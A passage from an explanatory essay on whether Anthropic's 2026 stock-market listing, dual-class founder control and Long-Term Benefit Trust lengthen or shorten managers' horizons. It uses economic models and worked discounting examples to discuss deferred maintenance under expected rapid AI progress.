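Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models compared less well with rivals'. Its revenue still rose 45% in those three months, but the slowdown suggests that falling behind can soon affect sales.

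A patient owner would also count the lost sales, so skipping the review isn't necessarily horizon neglect. It could be right for shareholders but bad for the public. A shared rule would change the calculation, because delaying every company by four weeks wouldn't change who is ahead. Amodei called for the industry to coordinate the pace of development, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. The landlord and tenant had a similar problem, because each did better by skimping whatever the other did.

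### Selling shares to the public

A stock-market listing could shorten managers' horizons by giving them a daily share price to worry about. Anthropic raised $81.3bn in its November listing, beating the $75bn record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

In Stein's model, the pressure depends on how many shares managers will soon sell. Existing shareholders sold only about 24 million shares in Anthropic's listing, at $83 each. That came to about $2bn, or just over 0.1% of the company's value of around $1.5tn. The listing therefore gave existing owners as a group little chance to cash in before any neglect showed. But it created a market where staff can later sell vested shares, and the research on managers suggests that the dates of those sales matter.

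The pressure should also be weaker for a young AI company, as it is for the start-up in Stein's model, because the company's value depends more on its next few AI models than on one quarter's costs. But investors do respond to quarterly figures. Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets implied a fall of about 4% in Anthropic's value on its third-quarter results, even though many people already knew it had been struggling against rivals.

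A listing can also pay for long-lived assets. Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4bn from the sale, and Amodei argued that the money would make it easier to resist pressure. After listing, SpaceX plans to spend $278bn on data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua. A company with plenty of cash has less excuse for postponing a cheap repair, though extra money doesn't guarantee better upkeep.

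### Who can overrule the share price

Anthropic has tried to protect long-term decisions through its ownership structure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, reports that the company's seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, so an outside investor can't win those votes without their support. This should reduce the threat of a takeover. In Stein's model, that threat has the same effect as planning to sell shares soon.

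Anthropic is also a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against the public's. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form allows directors to consider the public but doesn't make them answerable to it. Anthropic therefore created a trust whose five trustees can choose a majority of the board, but the trust's share gives them no financial stake in the company.

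The trustees can't gain from this year's profit through that share, and they have no shares in the trust to sell before the effects of neglect show. They don't gain from good upkeep either, so they need other reasons to care about the work, like the farm manager whom Holmström and Milgrom would pay a flat wage. They also need enough information to recognise when a team has put off an important repair.

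Their control is less complete than the board majority implies. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a seven-member board:

- The trust elects three directors directly.
- Other shareholders, including the founders, elect three.
- The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control.

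If the trust and the founders disagreed, the seventh director could have the deciding vote. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Much therefore depends on the founders' horizons. These may be unusually long, because the founders have publicly tied their reputations to safe AI, but they also have a business to run. The company warns investors in its prospectus that, for the public benefit, it may delay or give up opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. This leaves directors free to fund safety work but doesn't require them to spend any particular amount.

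Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once most of them have left and their special voting share is gone, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Shareholders could not then replace the whole board in a single annual vote. Longer terms give directors more time to see a project through, but they also let poor directors stay longer. A director who wants another term can still expect to be judged on her earlier decisions in the last year of her current one.

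### Planning for a world that may change soon

Some AI developers expect AI to transform the economy within a few years, which could lead them to put off work with distant benefits. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

Suppose a company could reorganise an old program for $1m and save $300,000 a year for the next ten years. Without discounting, the work would save $3m. If managers think there is a 20% chance each year that AI will make the program obsolete, the expected saving falls to about $1.07m, barely more than the cost. At 25%, it falls to about $850,000, so they leave the program as it is.

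If the managers' forecast of AI progress is reasonable, putting off this work is no more neglectful than leaving a roof unrepaired before demolition. If they are too confident, the program may suffer just as it would under a manager with a short horizon. The remedy would then be a better forecast, because delaying the managers' pay wouldn't change what they expect to happen.

Waiting can make sense even when the program will stay in use. If the old program costs an extra $300,000 a year and an AI agent will be able to do the $1m job for $200,000 next year, the company saves $500,000 by waiting. But a team might decide every year that a better agent is only a year away. If that agent never arrives, the company keeps paying the extra $300,000 a year to avoid a $1m job.

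The same belief can increase other kinds of upkeep. A developer who expects next year's models to be much more powerful has more reason to work on securing them now. The developer may also choose safety research that can finish before those models arrive instead of a ten-year project that might come too late.

Anthropic's contracts suggest that it is still planning for the 2030s. Its total commitments were $900.9bn in November 2026, and it expects nearly half of this spending to fall between 2031 and 2045. The commitments may also show how much the company is willing to bet on rapid growth, since they are far larger than its revenue, which was $33.2bn in the first nine months of 2026. If growth falls far short, Anthropic can lose only what it has, and its suppliers and lenders would bear part of the remaining cost.
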